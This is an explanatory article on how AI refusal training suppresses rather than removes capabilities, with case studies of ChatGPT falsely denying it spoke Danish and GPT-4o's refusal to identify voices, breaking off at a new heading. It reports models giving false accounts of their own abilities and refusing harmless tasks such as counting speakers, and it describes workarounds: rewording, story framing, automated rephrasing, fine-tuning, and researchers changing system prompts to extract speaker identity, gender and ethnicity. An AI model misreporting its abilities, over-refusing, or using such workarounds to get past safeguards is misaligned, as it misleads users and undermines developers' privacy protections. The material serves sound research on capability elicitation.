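# Training AI models to refuse tasks they can do, and whether the refusal can be made reliable

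## What it means to suppress a capability

AI developers sometimes train a language model to refuse a task it can do. A user may be unable to tell this refusal from inability. Suppose someone asks two models to translate an English sentence into Hungarian. Model A learned Hungarian from its training data, and its developer later trained it to decline translation requests. Model B's training data contained no Hungarian. Neither gives a translation. If the user asks instead for a short story in which a Hungarian grandmother speaks the sentence in her own language, model A may well write it correctly, but no wording will get a translation from model B. Model A's developer may have only made translation less convenient, rather than putting it out of users' reach.

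### How developers teach a model to refuse

A model usually acquires its capabilities and its refusals at different stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by a large international group of researchers, describes pretraining as the first stage and a very costly one. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In this stage, a language model predicts what comes next in a text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It learns Hungarian this way, because predicting the next word of a Hungarian newspaper article takes some grasp of the language. The product is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a request for a translation,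 it may produce the translation or three more requests of the same sort.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings, turns the base model into an assistant. In its simplest form, people or other models write instructions paired with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Refusal training works the same way, except that the "good answer" is a refusal. For example, the request "Translate this into Hungarian" is paired with "I'm sorry, but I don't offer translations." Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected and labelled more than 8,600 examples from public training sets of this kind in *Cannot or Should Not?* Companies keep their own sets largely private, so outsiders know little about which refusals they contain.

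Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model on people's judgements instead of written answers. The model produces several replies to the same request, people mark the one they prefer, and the training rewards the model for producing replies like it. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a translation, the model refuses more often. The raters' preferences may be all that defines what the model should refuse. According to von Recum and colleagues, annotators in early work at Anthropic picked the more helpful and less harmful reply at each turn of a conversation, without a clear list of what counted as unsafe.

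Both methods act on the model's outputs. Fine-tuning by example minimizes the loss −log p(y | x), where x is the request, y is the refusal someone wrote for it, and p is the probability the model gives to y. This loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, whether or not the model can still use Hungarian. Training does change the weights, which could weaken a skill, but lowering the loss does not require this.

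Developers also need specific examples of a workaround, a way of asking that gets a result the model should refuse, before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch known failures and attackers look for new ones.

### Capability, behaviour and elicitation

A model's capability is what it can do under the conditions that bring out its best performance, while its behaviour is what it does when someone asks in a given way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction. A model "exhibits" a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It "possesses" the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill.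 The paper's example is translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

The field has no agreed definition of a capability, and Greenblatt and colleagues call their own informal. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a more exact notation, f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, which means that a model f does approximately what a function g does on a set of inputs A. Specifying A matters because a model may translate Hungarian weather reports well and Hungarian poetry badly, so whether it can translate Hungarian depends on which texts are meant. The paper also distinguishes capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present. Much of the confusion about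 suppression comes from treating partially present capabilities as either completely absent or robustly present.

Elicitation is any method of bringing a capability out, such as prompting, showing examples or training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must test their models with methods that minimise under-elicitation, meaning results below what the model can really do. The methods must also match what potential misusers could manage, which may include better prompts, added tools, more computing time per answer and fine-tuning. The rule reflects the fact that failed prompts, however many, cannot prove that a capability is missing, because the next prompt might work and prove that the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability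 "hidden" from a developer who does not know the prompt that would bring it out.

Suppression makes a model stop showing a capability, whether or not the capability is still there. Removal changes the model so that it lacks the capability and would have to learn it again. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but it often only suppresses that knowledge. An observer who sees a skill return after fine-tuning may not know whether it had been suppressed or removed, because fine-tuning can both uncover an old skill and teach a new one. The amount of training needed to restore the skill is a fair practical guide. If ten example sentences restore fluent Hungarian, the language was already in the weights, since ten sentences are far too few to teach it.

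### Four reasons why a translation does not come

The clearest case is a trained refusal, in which model A replies that it does not offer translations. Von Recum and colleagues call this a "should not" refusal and distinguish it from a "cannot" refusal, which occurs when the model lacks the necessary knowledge or tool, or when the request is impossible.

A model may say it cannot do a task that it can do, as when ChatGPT claimed it could not speak other languages. Training makes such statements probable, and the model can produce them without checking what it is able to do. The wording is also ambiguous in everyday English, since "I can't help with that" may mean either "I am unable to" or "I am not allowed to".

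Models seem rarely to claim falsely that they can't fulfil a harmful request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the replies that did not comply by the reason they gave. About 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed inability. The older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Because all the requests were harmful, the study has little bearing on how models turn down an innocent task such as translation. Li and colleagues judged each reply by what it delivered, because they found that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree and then don't do it.

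The third possibility lies outside the weights, in the system prompt, which is standing text from the developer that the software places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a line from the system prompt of Anthropic's assistant Claude that told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind". To a user who uploads a photograph, a model following that instruction looks just like one that cannot recognise faces. Willison wondered whether the model would be better with faces than expected when programmers used it without the prompt. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 barred the model from reproducing song lyrics. Anthropic also tried to block workarounds by instruction alone, telling the model that after one refusal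 it should keep declining narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation.

An instruction of this sort doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects only the products that include it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the prompts published there apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 also guards against the model wrongly claiming that it can't do something. Before the model replies that it has no access to, say, the user's calendar, it must search for a tool that would provide access.

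The last case is a real lack of ability, as in model B, which often does not look like a refusal. A model that doesn't know Hungarian may still produce wrong text that looks Hungarian, and von Recum and colleagues cite several studies in which models handled unanswerable questions badly or overstated their confidence. A model's own account of what it can do is therefore weak evidence, whether it claims an ability or denies one. Testers can get better evidence by removing the system prompt, rewording the request, adding a few worked examples, and finally fine-tuning the model. If the translation appears at any of these steps, and the testers did not supply the answer, the model had at least part of the ability.

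### Refusal rate and accuracy

A little arithmetic keeps refusal and inability apart. Let r be the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines for whatever stated reason. Let a be the accuracy on the requests that it does answer, and s the overall success rate, the share of all requests that end in a correct answer. Out of N requests the model answers (1 − r)N, and a share a of those answers is correct, so dividing by N gives

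s = (1 − r) × a.

Suppose that before refusal training, a model answers every translation request and gets 80% right, so r = 0, a = 0.8 and s = 0.8. Training raises r to 0.95 and leaves a unchanged. Of 1,000 requests, the model now declines 950 and answers 50, 40 of them correctly, so s = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Someone who looks only at s would think the skill had almost disappeared. Then a user finds a rewording that the model declines only 10% of the time. With r = 0.1, s rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 without any further training.

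| Situation (invented figures) | r | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After refusal training, plain request | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| After refusal training, reworded request | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Same, with a clumsy rewording that lowers quality | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| A model that barely learned the language | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The plain request after refusal training and the model that barely learned the language give the same s for opposite reasons. Refusal training raises r, while removing a capability requires lowering a under every wording of the request. Testing whether a skill is gone therefore requires getting r low and then measuring a. If r is 1, there are no answers to grade, so a is undefined and the refusals give no evidence about the capability. If r is 0.95, 50 answers narrow a only to between roughly 0.7 and 0.9, and those answers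 may come from unusual requests that slipped past the refusal. Even a low value of a doesn't prove that the skill is gone, because a developer can train a model to answer badly on purpose, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in their experiments.

A high refusal rate on single requests can still be modest protection against a user who keeps trying. If a model refused a request 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who sent it 20 times would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. In practice, a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse it again, so plain repetition works less often than this, but persistent users also vary the wording.

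### What "reliable" means depends on access

How far a user can lower r depends on how much access the user has to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three levels of access matter for refusals.

Most people can only send prompts, through an app or an API. They can reword or repeat a request and add examples, but the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can also watch for abuse, close accounts and retrain the model when someone finds a new workaround. A refusal is reliable at this level if s stays low under every wording that users are likely to find, for as long as the company keeps repairing the model. This is hard to achieve because there are so many ways to ask for the same thing.

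Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and runs it without giving the customer the weights. This lets the customer train the refusal away rather than search for a prompt that gets around it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid safety training. They also note that their notion of possessing a capability is based on prompting, so it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily restore. To be reliable in this setting, a refusal has to survive training on the customer's data, unless the company detects the attempt to remove it by inspecting the uploaded examples or the finished copy.

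With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machine. No system prompt applies unless the user writes one, the developer cannot see the requests, and the user can fine-tune the model as often as they can afford to. The developer also cannot recall the release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misusers, but other copies stay in circulation. The only sensible standard at this level is that a suppressed skill is reliably out of reach if restoring it takes about as much data and computing as teaching it to a model that never had it, at which point the skill has effectively been removed.

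A model can also change level without its developer's consent if someone steals its weights. The same survey reported no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could start fine-tuning the model the same day, and the developer may have tested its refusals only against prompts.

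## ChatGPT's claim that it could not speak other languages

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The public could only type messages and read the replies, but users soon found the model denying abilities it had. The clearest example is a conversation in Danish that Reddit user MulleDK19 posted with an English translation.

### A conversation in Danish

The user asked ChatGPT in English to speak Danish. It replied in Danish that it could speak only English. When the user asked in Danish whether it was sure, ChatGPT answered that its only function was to respond to questions in English and that it could neither speak nor understand any other language. The user remarked that it spoke good Danish for someone who couldn't. ChatGPT thanked the user for the compliment and repeated the denial.

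The conversation then turned to arithmetic, again in Danish. Two people have five coins each, and each gives one to charity. ChatGPT worked out that they would have four each and eight in all, and that if one then gave their remaining coins to the other, the other would have eight. When the user asked it to say that in Danish, ChatGPT replied in Danish that it could not.

The last topic in the conversation was grammar. Danish verbs usually end in -r in the present tense, but the -r is often hard to hear, so even Danes get it wrong in writing. ChatGPT did not at first recognise the everyday Danish name for this ending. After the user gave an example verb, it explained the present tense correctly and illustrated it with a Danish sentence meaning "I am learning Danish". It then refused to produce a table of these verb forms, saying it did not know Danish.

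All ten of ChatGPT's replies are in Danish, and in six of them it denies knowing Danish. The user got everything they asked for except the verb table. ChatGPT's denial that it understood Danish is false, because it solved a word problem, which it could not have done without understanding the words. We can't tell from the conversation how well ChatGPT could translate, since the user never gave it a text to translate.

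The six denials are not independent tests. A language model receives the conversation so far as input each time it writes a reply, and a speaker who has just denied knowing Danish will probably keep denying it. The first denial therefore made the later ones more likely, and three of the replies include the phrase "as I said before". A new conversation might have gone differently.

The archived copy of the conversation is undated. The conversation can't predate ChatGPT's release, and in it ChatGPT describes itself as a language model trained by OpenAI, as it also does in transcripts from 11 December 2022. The conversation therefore most likely dates from December 2022, but the wording alone can't rule out a somewhat later date.

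### Chinese in the same month

ChatGPT did, however, translate without objection in tests between 11 and 13 December by the Edinburgh computer scientist Iain Murray, described in *Playing with ChatGPT as a translator and language-learning tool* (2022). One test used a Chinese sentence that means "She never eats breakfast". Eight commercial translation systems, including Google's and DeepL's, had all translated it as "She doesn't eat breakfast every day", which suggests that she eats it on some days. ChatGPT made the same mistake. When Murray asked whether it was sure, it described its "main function" as helping with "language-related tasks such as translation".

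Murray then tried to get a better translation, but telling ChatGPT to be careful or warning it about ambiguity did not help. When Murray asked in Chinese whether it would be surprising if a friend described by the sentence had eaten breakfast on Monday, ChatGPT answered in Chinese that it would, and gave the right reason. It then translated this answer into good English. So ChatGPT could use the sentence's meaning to answer a question, even though it lost that meaning when translating the sentence itself.

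Going through the sentence word by word also helped. ChatGPT explained that the word *dōu* stresses that the statement holds without exception, and after two more questions it gave "She never eats breakfast". On 13 December, it got the sentence right after Murray asked it to explain the difference between two English versions. It then failed on a sentence of the same form about dental floss. When Murray pointed out the inconsistency, it defended contradictory readings.

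These failures look like the result of a partly learned skill. ChatGPT declined none of the translation requests, and its accuracy depended on how Murray approached the sentence. Suppression is a poor explanation for the mistranslation, because the eight commercial systems built for translation made it too. In the Danish conversation, by contrast, ChatGPT's Danish was good, but it refused to make a table of verbs.

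ChatGPT's stated function in one conversation was only to answer in English, while its stated main function in the other included translation. The difference may be due entirely to how the two users asked. Murray requested a translation, whereas MulleDK19 opened with a request that drew attention to which languages the model could speak. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two conversations.

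The denial later seems to have faded. *ChatGPT is a marvel of multilingualism*, a newspaper column, reports that when asked in Spanish how many languages it could speak, ChatGPT answered "more than 50". The columnist switched to Portuguese without warning and got a short biography in impeccable Portuguese, though it got the subject of study and the university wrong. The column adds that Danish has only about 5.5 million speakers, many of whom write online in English, so ChatGPT must have learned it from far less text than more widely spoken languages.

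### Did OpenAI suppress translation?

One simple explanation for the Danish conversation is that OpenAI wanted an English-only product and trained ChatGPT to refuse other languages, but did so badly. If so, this would be an early case of a company trying and failing to suppress a model's skill.

The details fit this explanation poorly. A company that wanted replies only in English would presumably train on examples in which the assistant answers a Danish message with a refusal in English. But ChatGPT refused in Danish, which such training should have prevented. It also translated Chinese for Murray on request.

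ChatGPT denied other skills too. On 6 December 2022 ribesg (2022), a member of an online chat group for Kotlin programmers, complained that ChatGPT kept claiming it did not know how to code. Another member had seen this message at most a couple of times and posted an example of ChatGPT's work that they considered stunningly good. ribesg replied that the denial had come up in roughly the first ten attempts, before ribesg worked out how to word the questions. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to show off programming and is unlikely to have banned it, so a false denial of a skill does not prove that the company banned that skill.

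The most relevant statement from OpenAI's staff came in May 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Schulman, who had led the creation of ChatGPT, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman said that a model fine-tuned entirely on English data will also behave reasonably in other languages. It sometimes replies in the wrong language, he said, but usually picks the right one, by which he meant that it answers Spanish questions in Spanish. Someone enforcing an English-only policy would be unlikely to call that the right language. However, Schulman was speaking of fine-tuning in general and did not mention any decision made in 2022 about translation.

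An anonymous OpenAI employee reportedly told a user who was testing the 15 December version of ChatGPT that the company already knew it was difficult to get the model to write in languages other than English. If this hearsay is accurate, people inside OpenAI regarded the problem as a defect.

The evidence shows that ChatGPT falsely denied being able to speak other languages. It is fair to say that training suppressed some language tasks in some conversations, but there is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. A hidden instruction or a few badly chosen training examples may have contributed, and the conversations alone can't rule them out.

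### How a denial spreads beyond what was taught

A better explanation is that OpenAI taught ChatGPT to deny abilities it lacked, and it learned to deny abilities it had as well. In December 2022, some AI safety researchers guessed that human trainers had written a few replies in which the assistant says it cannot browse the internet, and that the model then gave similar replies about other abilities.

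Schulman's account to Patel supports the first half of this guess. Early versions of the model would claim to have sent an email or offer to call a taxi, though it could do neither. OpenAI therefore collected examples in which the model explained that it lacked such an ability. Schulman recalled about 30 examples, though he was unsure of the exact number. They were enough to correct the behavior even when mixed in with all the other training data, and the correction carried over to "all sorts of capabilities we didn't train for".

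Schulman told this as a success, since a model that has learned not to fake an email should not fake a phone call either. The same process can go too far, though. Suppose that each of the 30 examples pairs a request for some ability with a denial. Two rules fit them equally well:

- deny an ability if you lack it;
- deny an ability whenever the subject comes up.

Both rules predict the same reply to every request in the set, so they have the same loss, and training on these examples does not favor the correct one. The rules predict different replies only for abilities the model has, so the developer must add examples of these, such as a question about Danish with the answer "yes". ChatGPT's training also included many examples of the assistant helping, which is presumably why it did most tasks and denied abilities mainly when the wording resembled a question about its limits.

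The correct rule is also harder to learn, because it requires knowing what the model can do. Most of the pretraining text was written before ChatGPT existed, so it contained little about ChatGPT's abilities. Human raters could have made the problem worse, because a rater with no time to check might prefer a long, official-sounding denial to a short accurate answer. Each such choice would reward the model for giving the stock denial.

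Schulman's remark about English-only fine-tuning suggests how ChatGPT could have come to deny, in good Danish, that it spoke Danish. The model could have learned in English to deny abilities, carried this over to other languages as it does with other things it learns, and then replied in the language of the conversation. Schulman did not make this connection himself, and he was recalling events from about a year and a half earlier. OpenAI has also not published results from retraining the model without the 30 examples to see whether the denial goes away. But unlike the story of a ban, this account explains both the denial and the language it came in.

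It also fits stranger cases. When one user repeated a question, about 80% of ChatGPT's replies said it could not generate random numbers. OpenAI is very unlikely to have written training examples against generating random numbers. The other 20% of replies said it could, so the denial was a matter of chance and did not reflect a consistent assessment of its abilities.

Models also overstated their abilities. A user found that the December version of ChatGPT could understand sentences that mixed English and Spanish but usually failed to write them. When asked for a mixture, it would write plain Spanish and describe the result as mixed.

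### The patch hypothesis

Within a day of ChatGPT's release, users also found that they could often get answers OpenAI did want the model to withhold if they rephrased the request or made it indirectly, for instance as part of a story. People who worked on AI safety spent much of December arguing about what this meant. One lasting argument from that debate concerns why a skill survives training against it.

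The argument is that training a skill out of a neural network is harder than training it in. To predict a large part of the internet's text, a network has to learn general skills that are spread over many of its weights, and other skills come to depend on them. A grasp of Danish grammar, for example, may help with Danish recipes, Danish court rulings and perhaps Norwegian. When fine-tuning later penalises the use of a skill, the network can either dismantle the skill everywhere or learn a patch that suppresses it in the penalised context. The patch takes a much smaller change, so training will probably find it first.

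The mathematics of fine-tuning gives the argument some support. Suppose the model gives probability p to a word in the desired refusal. Training pushes that word's score up with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the push is 90 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.1. Once a patch has made the refusal nearly certain, training does little to change anything else, so the weights that hold the skill may never be pushed much.

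A second, weaker explanation offered at the time was that momentum might discourage fine-tuning from reversing what pretraining built. Training programs commonly use momentum, which means that each change to the weights includes a fading share of earlier changes. At the common setting of 0.9, a change from 100 steps earlier keeps only 0.9<sup>100</sup> of its influence, about 0.003%. Pretraining takes many thousands of steps, so almost none of its momentum could last far into fine-tuning, even if the developer did not reset it.

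The patch hypothesis was a conjecture, and its proponent admitted that nobody could then see inside a network well enough to check it. Researchers have since tested it by experiment, as "What fine-tuning leaves in the model" describes. The Danish conversation is only weak evidence for it. A model trained to say in Danish that it can't speak Danish needs the language to write the denial, so nothing in that training would have pushed it to forget Danish.

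The hypothesis also covers only training that rewards refusals. If a developer instead penalised the knowledge under many wordings, the small patch might no longer be enough. The argument gives a reason to expect removal to be difficult, but does not show that it is impossible.

### People also hold things back

One participant in the debate accepted the patch hypothesis but found it incomplete. People who learn not to discuss a subject do not forget it. They presumably learn to notice when they are about to bring it up, and stop themselves. This is also a patch, and the hypothesis does not explain why it seems to work far better in people than it did in ChatGPT.

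The participant suggested that the problem was a shortage of data. A model has far less text from which to learn when to refuse than it has for learning to speak. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model ChatGPT was developed from, on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a browser, was trained on about 20,000 human comparisons between answers. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per comparison, this comes to 20 million tokens, or one for every 15,000 used in pretraining.

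Others questioned whether people are so good at this. People blurt out secrets, and no one faces a crowd of strangers who try new approaches all day and tell each other what worked. A person can also consider who is asking and why, which ChatGPT was much worse at, so it often complied when a request came with an innocent-sounding reason.

A third reply was that if the patch was trained on the usual way of asking a question, a request for a poem on the same subject may not activate it. Developers have to anticipate such workarounds, but a user needs to find only one they missed. More data would help only if it included unusual requests and the model learned what they have in common, not just a list of them.

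### What OpenAI knew, and whether refusals could improve

Users got around ChatGPT's refusals so quickly that critics thought OpenAI had been caught unprepared. They believed the company had made an honest effort but lacked people who were good at breaking things. The false denials seemed to support this view. Whoever trained ChatGPT to say it lacked an ability surely hadn't meant it to lie to users, so they must have thought the statement was more or less true.

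The reply was that OpenAI's researchers almost certainly knew the model still had the abilities, because no one familiar with this kind of training would expect it to remove them. OpenAI had also warned at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and the workarounds were easy to find. Releasing it anyway could be reasonable, because much of the information could be found with a web search, and a user who has to work around a refusal bears much of the responsibility for the answer.

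Critics answered that it is easy to claim after a failure that you expected it. They suggested that OpenAI could have published its predictions in advance, in scrambled form if necessary, and revealed them once users had found the same weaknesses. This is a good suggestion for future releases, but the lack of such a record doesn't show that OpenAI was surprised. The leading critic later conceded that the company had probably not trained ChatGPT to make each denial individually.

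Both sides confused whether OpenAI expected some of its intended refusals to fail with whether anyone had foreseen that ChatGPT would deny knowing Danish. OpenAI's warning, which concerned harmful requests, is good evidence that the company expected such failures, but it has no bearing on the second question. OpenAI could have known that the skill remained in the weights and still been surprised that ChatGPT denied having it.

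The participants also disagreed about whether refusals would become reliable. The pessimists held that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, however much developers adjust its outputs. The optimists expected refusals to become robust enough for practical purposes. They thought this would be easier than stopping models from making things up because it should take fewer examples, though developers would need strong attacks to train against. They expected false statements about the model's own abilities to be even easier to correct, and thought the main difficulty would be how many there are.

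According to an account from March 2023, quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping the model would learn to ignore them. OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT several times since November, according to the same account. Within days of the release, users had noticed that some wordings had stopped working. The model may have learned something general about indirect requests, or OpenAI may only have covered the particular wordings in circulation.

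Stricter training can also block legitimate requests. To help teachers recognise bullying, a model has to describe what bullies do, and a ban on the whole subject would prevent that. A developer who wants few wrong refusals must therefore allow the subject and rely on the model to judge the purpose of each request, which lets users get past the refusal by asking indirectly and hiding their purpose.

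The two forecasts are more compatible than they sound. If a refusal holds against 999 wordings in 1,000, then by the same arithmetic as for repeated requests, a person who tries ten wordings succeeds about 1% of the time, and a program that tries 5,000 succeeds more than 99% of the time. The same refusal is good enough against the person but nearly worthless against the program. In December 2022 people were already proposing programs that would detect a refusal and automatically resend the request in another form. To stop such programs, a company also needs to detect and block repeated attempts, and the later gains described in "Filters and access limits around the model" came partly from such measures.

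## GPT-4o's refusal to identify people by voice

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which processes text, images and sound in a single network, to refuse to identify people by voice. It did so because a model able to identify speakers could threaten people's privacy and help with surveillance, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's safety testing. OpenAI published the rule it taught the model and measured how often the model followed it, so its intentions are clearer than they are for Danish. Nobody outside the company knows whether it meant ChatGPT to deny knowing that language. Researchers at Princeton University later got around the voice refusal by changing the system prompt.

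### Faces before voices

OpenAI had already suppressed a similar ability in GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model could recognise prominent people from photographs, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures on the internet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, along with pictures of employees to represent people less in the public eye. OpenAI got the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and reported that its accuracy at doing so fell to 0%.

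In OpenAI's accuracy tests, GPT-4V chose among five answers, so a model that recognised nobody would still be right about a fifth of the time by guessing. GPT-4V's score of zero makes sense if it refused nearly every time and OpenAI counted refusals as wrong. In that case, the score doesn't show whether GPT-4V could still recognise the faces.

The refusal also made the model less useful to blind people. OpenAI was testing GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, whose app describes photographs to blind users. Many testers wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI decided to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped one day to find a way for blind users to identify people too.

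### The rule OpenAI taught GPT-4o

GPT-4o must not identify a speaker from the sound of their voice. It may name the speaker if the content of the recording explicitly identifies them, and it may say who a famous quotation comes from. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4o should answer "Abraham Lincoln" when asked to identify a random person saying "four score and seven years ago", but should refuse to identify a celebrity saying a random sentence.

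Refusing to identify people by voice is harder to teach than a ban on a subject. A user might ask "Who is this?" and expect a name whether or not the model is allowed to answer, so the model has to learn which evidence it may use.

More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, looked for risks in GPT-4o from March to late June 2024, and identifying people was one of their topics. OpenAI built measurable tests from findings like theirs and fine-tuned the model. For speaker identification it compared an early version with the one it released:

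| Correct response | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the voice | 83% | 98% |
| Comply, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |

Both figures went up, whereas a model that had only learned to refuse more often would have done worse on the quotations. The training therefore taught GPT-4o at least part of the distinction, although the released model still mishandled 17% of the requests it should have answered.

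The early version already refused in 83% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI did not explain why, but it found that refusals of harmful requests carried over well from text to audio, and something similar may have happened here.

OpenAI did not publish how accurately either version named speakers when it did answer, so its results show how GPT-4o behaved but not how well it could identify people by voice. They also don't show how much the 98% figure would change if the requests were worded differently.

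### Similar tasks, different answers

Outside testers soon found that the refusals were inconsistent. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the October 2024 version on a large collection of tasks involving speech, music and other sounds. Two of the tasks were essentially the same, deciding whether two clips had the same speaker, but GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other. They suspected that the wording of the instructions caused the difference, though the quality of the recordings may also have contributed.

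GPT-4o also refused tasks with no obvious risk, such as counting the speakers in a recording or naming the genre of a piece of music. On three tests of detecting faked audio, it refused so often that its accuracy was 1.57%, 0% and 0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Lin and colleagues thought some of the music refusals came from training the model not to guess at tasks it does badly. If so, GPT-4o gave the same refusal for tasks it was not allowed to do and tasks it could not do.

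Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-SpeechBench*, found a similar mixture of refusals and answers when they tested speaker matching in several Southeast Asian languages. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the requests and was right on every one it answered. It scored 14.5 out of 100 overall, close to the 15.6 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model. Qwen also refused often, but it was less accurate than GPT-4o when it answered, a difference the overall scores don't show.

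GPT-4o's perfect record may overstate its ability, however, because it answered only a tenth of the requests and those could have been the easiest. No other model in the study scored above about 58 on the full set. Liao and colleagues attribute the refusals to a privacy policy against identifying speakers. Matching two voices is not the same as naming a speaker, but someone with a labelled recording of a person could use it to check whether an anonymous voice belongs to that person.

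### Twelve public figures

*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether GPT-4o would name people from their voices. The Princeton team chose 12 public figures and collected one to two hours of YouTube videos of each, all published after June 2024. GPT-4o's pretraining data ended in October 2023, so it should not have included these recordings. The team then cut 150 random clips per person, 50 each of 5, 10 and 15 seconds.

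A speaker's words can reveal who they are, even without the voice. The team therefore had GPT-4o transcribe each clip and try to name the speaker from the transcript alone, then discarded every clip whose speaker it identified. This removed 119 of Donald Trump's 150 clips but only 11 of the poet Ocean Vuong's.

The team then gave GPT-4o the audio from the remaining clips. They ran each clip with five different system prompts and took the most common reply as the model's answer. Changing the system prompt was enough to get past most of the refusals.

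| Speaker | Clips left | Refused | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, politician | 31 | 16.1% | 100.0% |
| Kamala Harris, politician | 131 | 6.9% | 72.1% |
| Grant Sanderson, YouTuber | 94 | 7.4% | 70.1% |
| Barack Obama, politician | 92 | 2.2% | 64.4% |
| Vandana Shiva, activist | 131 | 1.5% | 52.7% |
| Samuel Jackson, actor | 123 | 2.4% | 49.2% |
| Andrew Ng, AI researcher | 130 | 3.1% | 43.7% |
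| Billie Eilish, singer | 105 | 10.5% | 42.6% |
| Nikki Glaser, comedian | 145 | 6.9% | 40.7% |
| Fei-Fei Li, AI researcher | 130 | 3.1% | 35.7% |
| Jimmy Donaldson, YouTuber | 95 | 2.3% | 31.8% |
| Ocean Vuong, poet | 139 | 6.5% | 11.5% |

By the success formula, s = (1 − r) × a, GPT-4o's success rate for Trump was (1 − 0.161) × 1 = 0.839, or 26 of 31 clips. For Vuong, it was (1 − 0.065) × 0.115 = 0.108, or 15 of 139. GPT-4o refused less often for Vuong than for Trump, but its success rate was almost eight times lower because it had learned Vuong's voice much less well. Most private people are probably closer to Vuong than to Trump, since the training data would contain few recordings that link their voices to their names. This is a guess, because He and colleagues tested public figures.

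Across 12 speakers, GPT-4o refused to identify the voice in about 5% of the clips and named the right person in a little under 45%. It had no list of names to choose from, so luck cannot explain the correct answers. The model could still identify people by voice after the refusal training.

The exact percentages are less certain. When the five replies tied, the team counted the correct name as the answer, which raises the accuracy slightly. Clips of the same person could overlap, so 139 clips are weaker evidence than 139 separate recordings. The model may also have used the words together with the voice. A transcript about poetry does not identify Vuong by itself, but combined with a rough impression of the speaker's age and accent, it could narrow the choice to a few people.

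We also can't compare He et al.'s 5% refusal rate directly with OpenAI's 98%, because the recordings and requests were different. He et al. did not report how often GPT-4o refused a plain request to name these speakers, but they did compare plain requests with changed system prompts for other personal traits that OpenAI had trained the model not to infer. When asked plainly whether a speaker was male or female, GPT-4o refused every time. With changed system prompts, it answered correctly about 93% of the time in one scenario and 91% in another, using 43 synthetic voices.

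The results for ethnicity were more mixed. GPT-4o again refused every plain request, and with changed system prompts its refusal rate fell to between 23% and 57%, depending on the group. Its answers were right for 91% of the Black speakers but for none of the Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern speakers, so getting past the refusal revealed a skill for only some groups.

He and his colleagues wrote their own system prompts, which developers using OpenAI's API can do but ordinary ChatGPT users cannot. They did not test whether the same text would work in a user's message. Their results show that the refusal was unreliable against developers, who could get around it without fine-tuning the model or having access to its weights.

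### An instruction not to judge emotion

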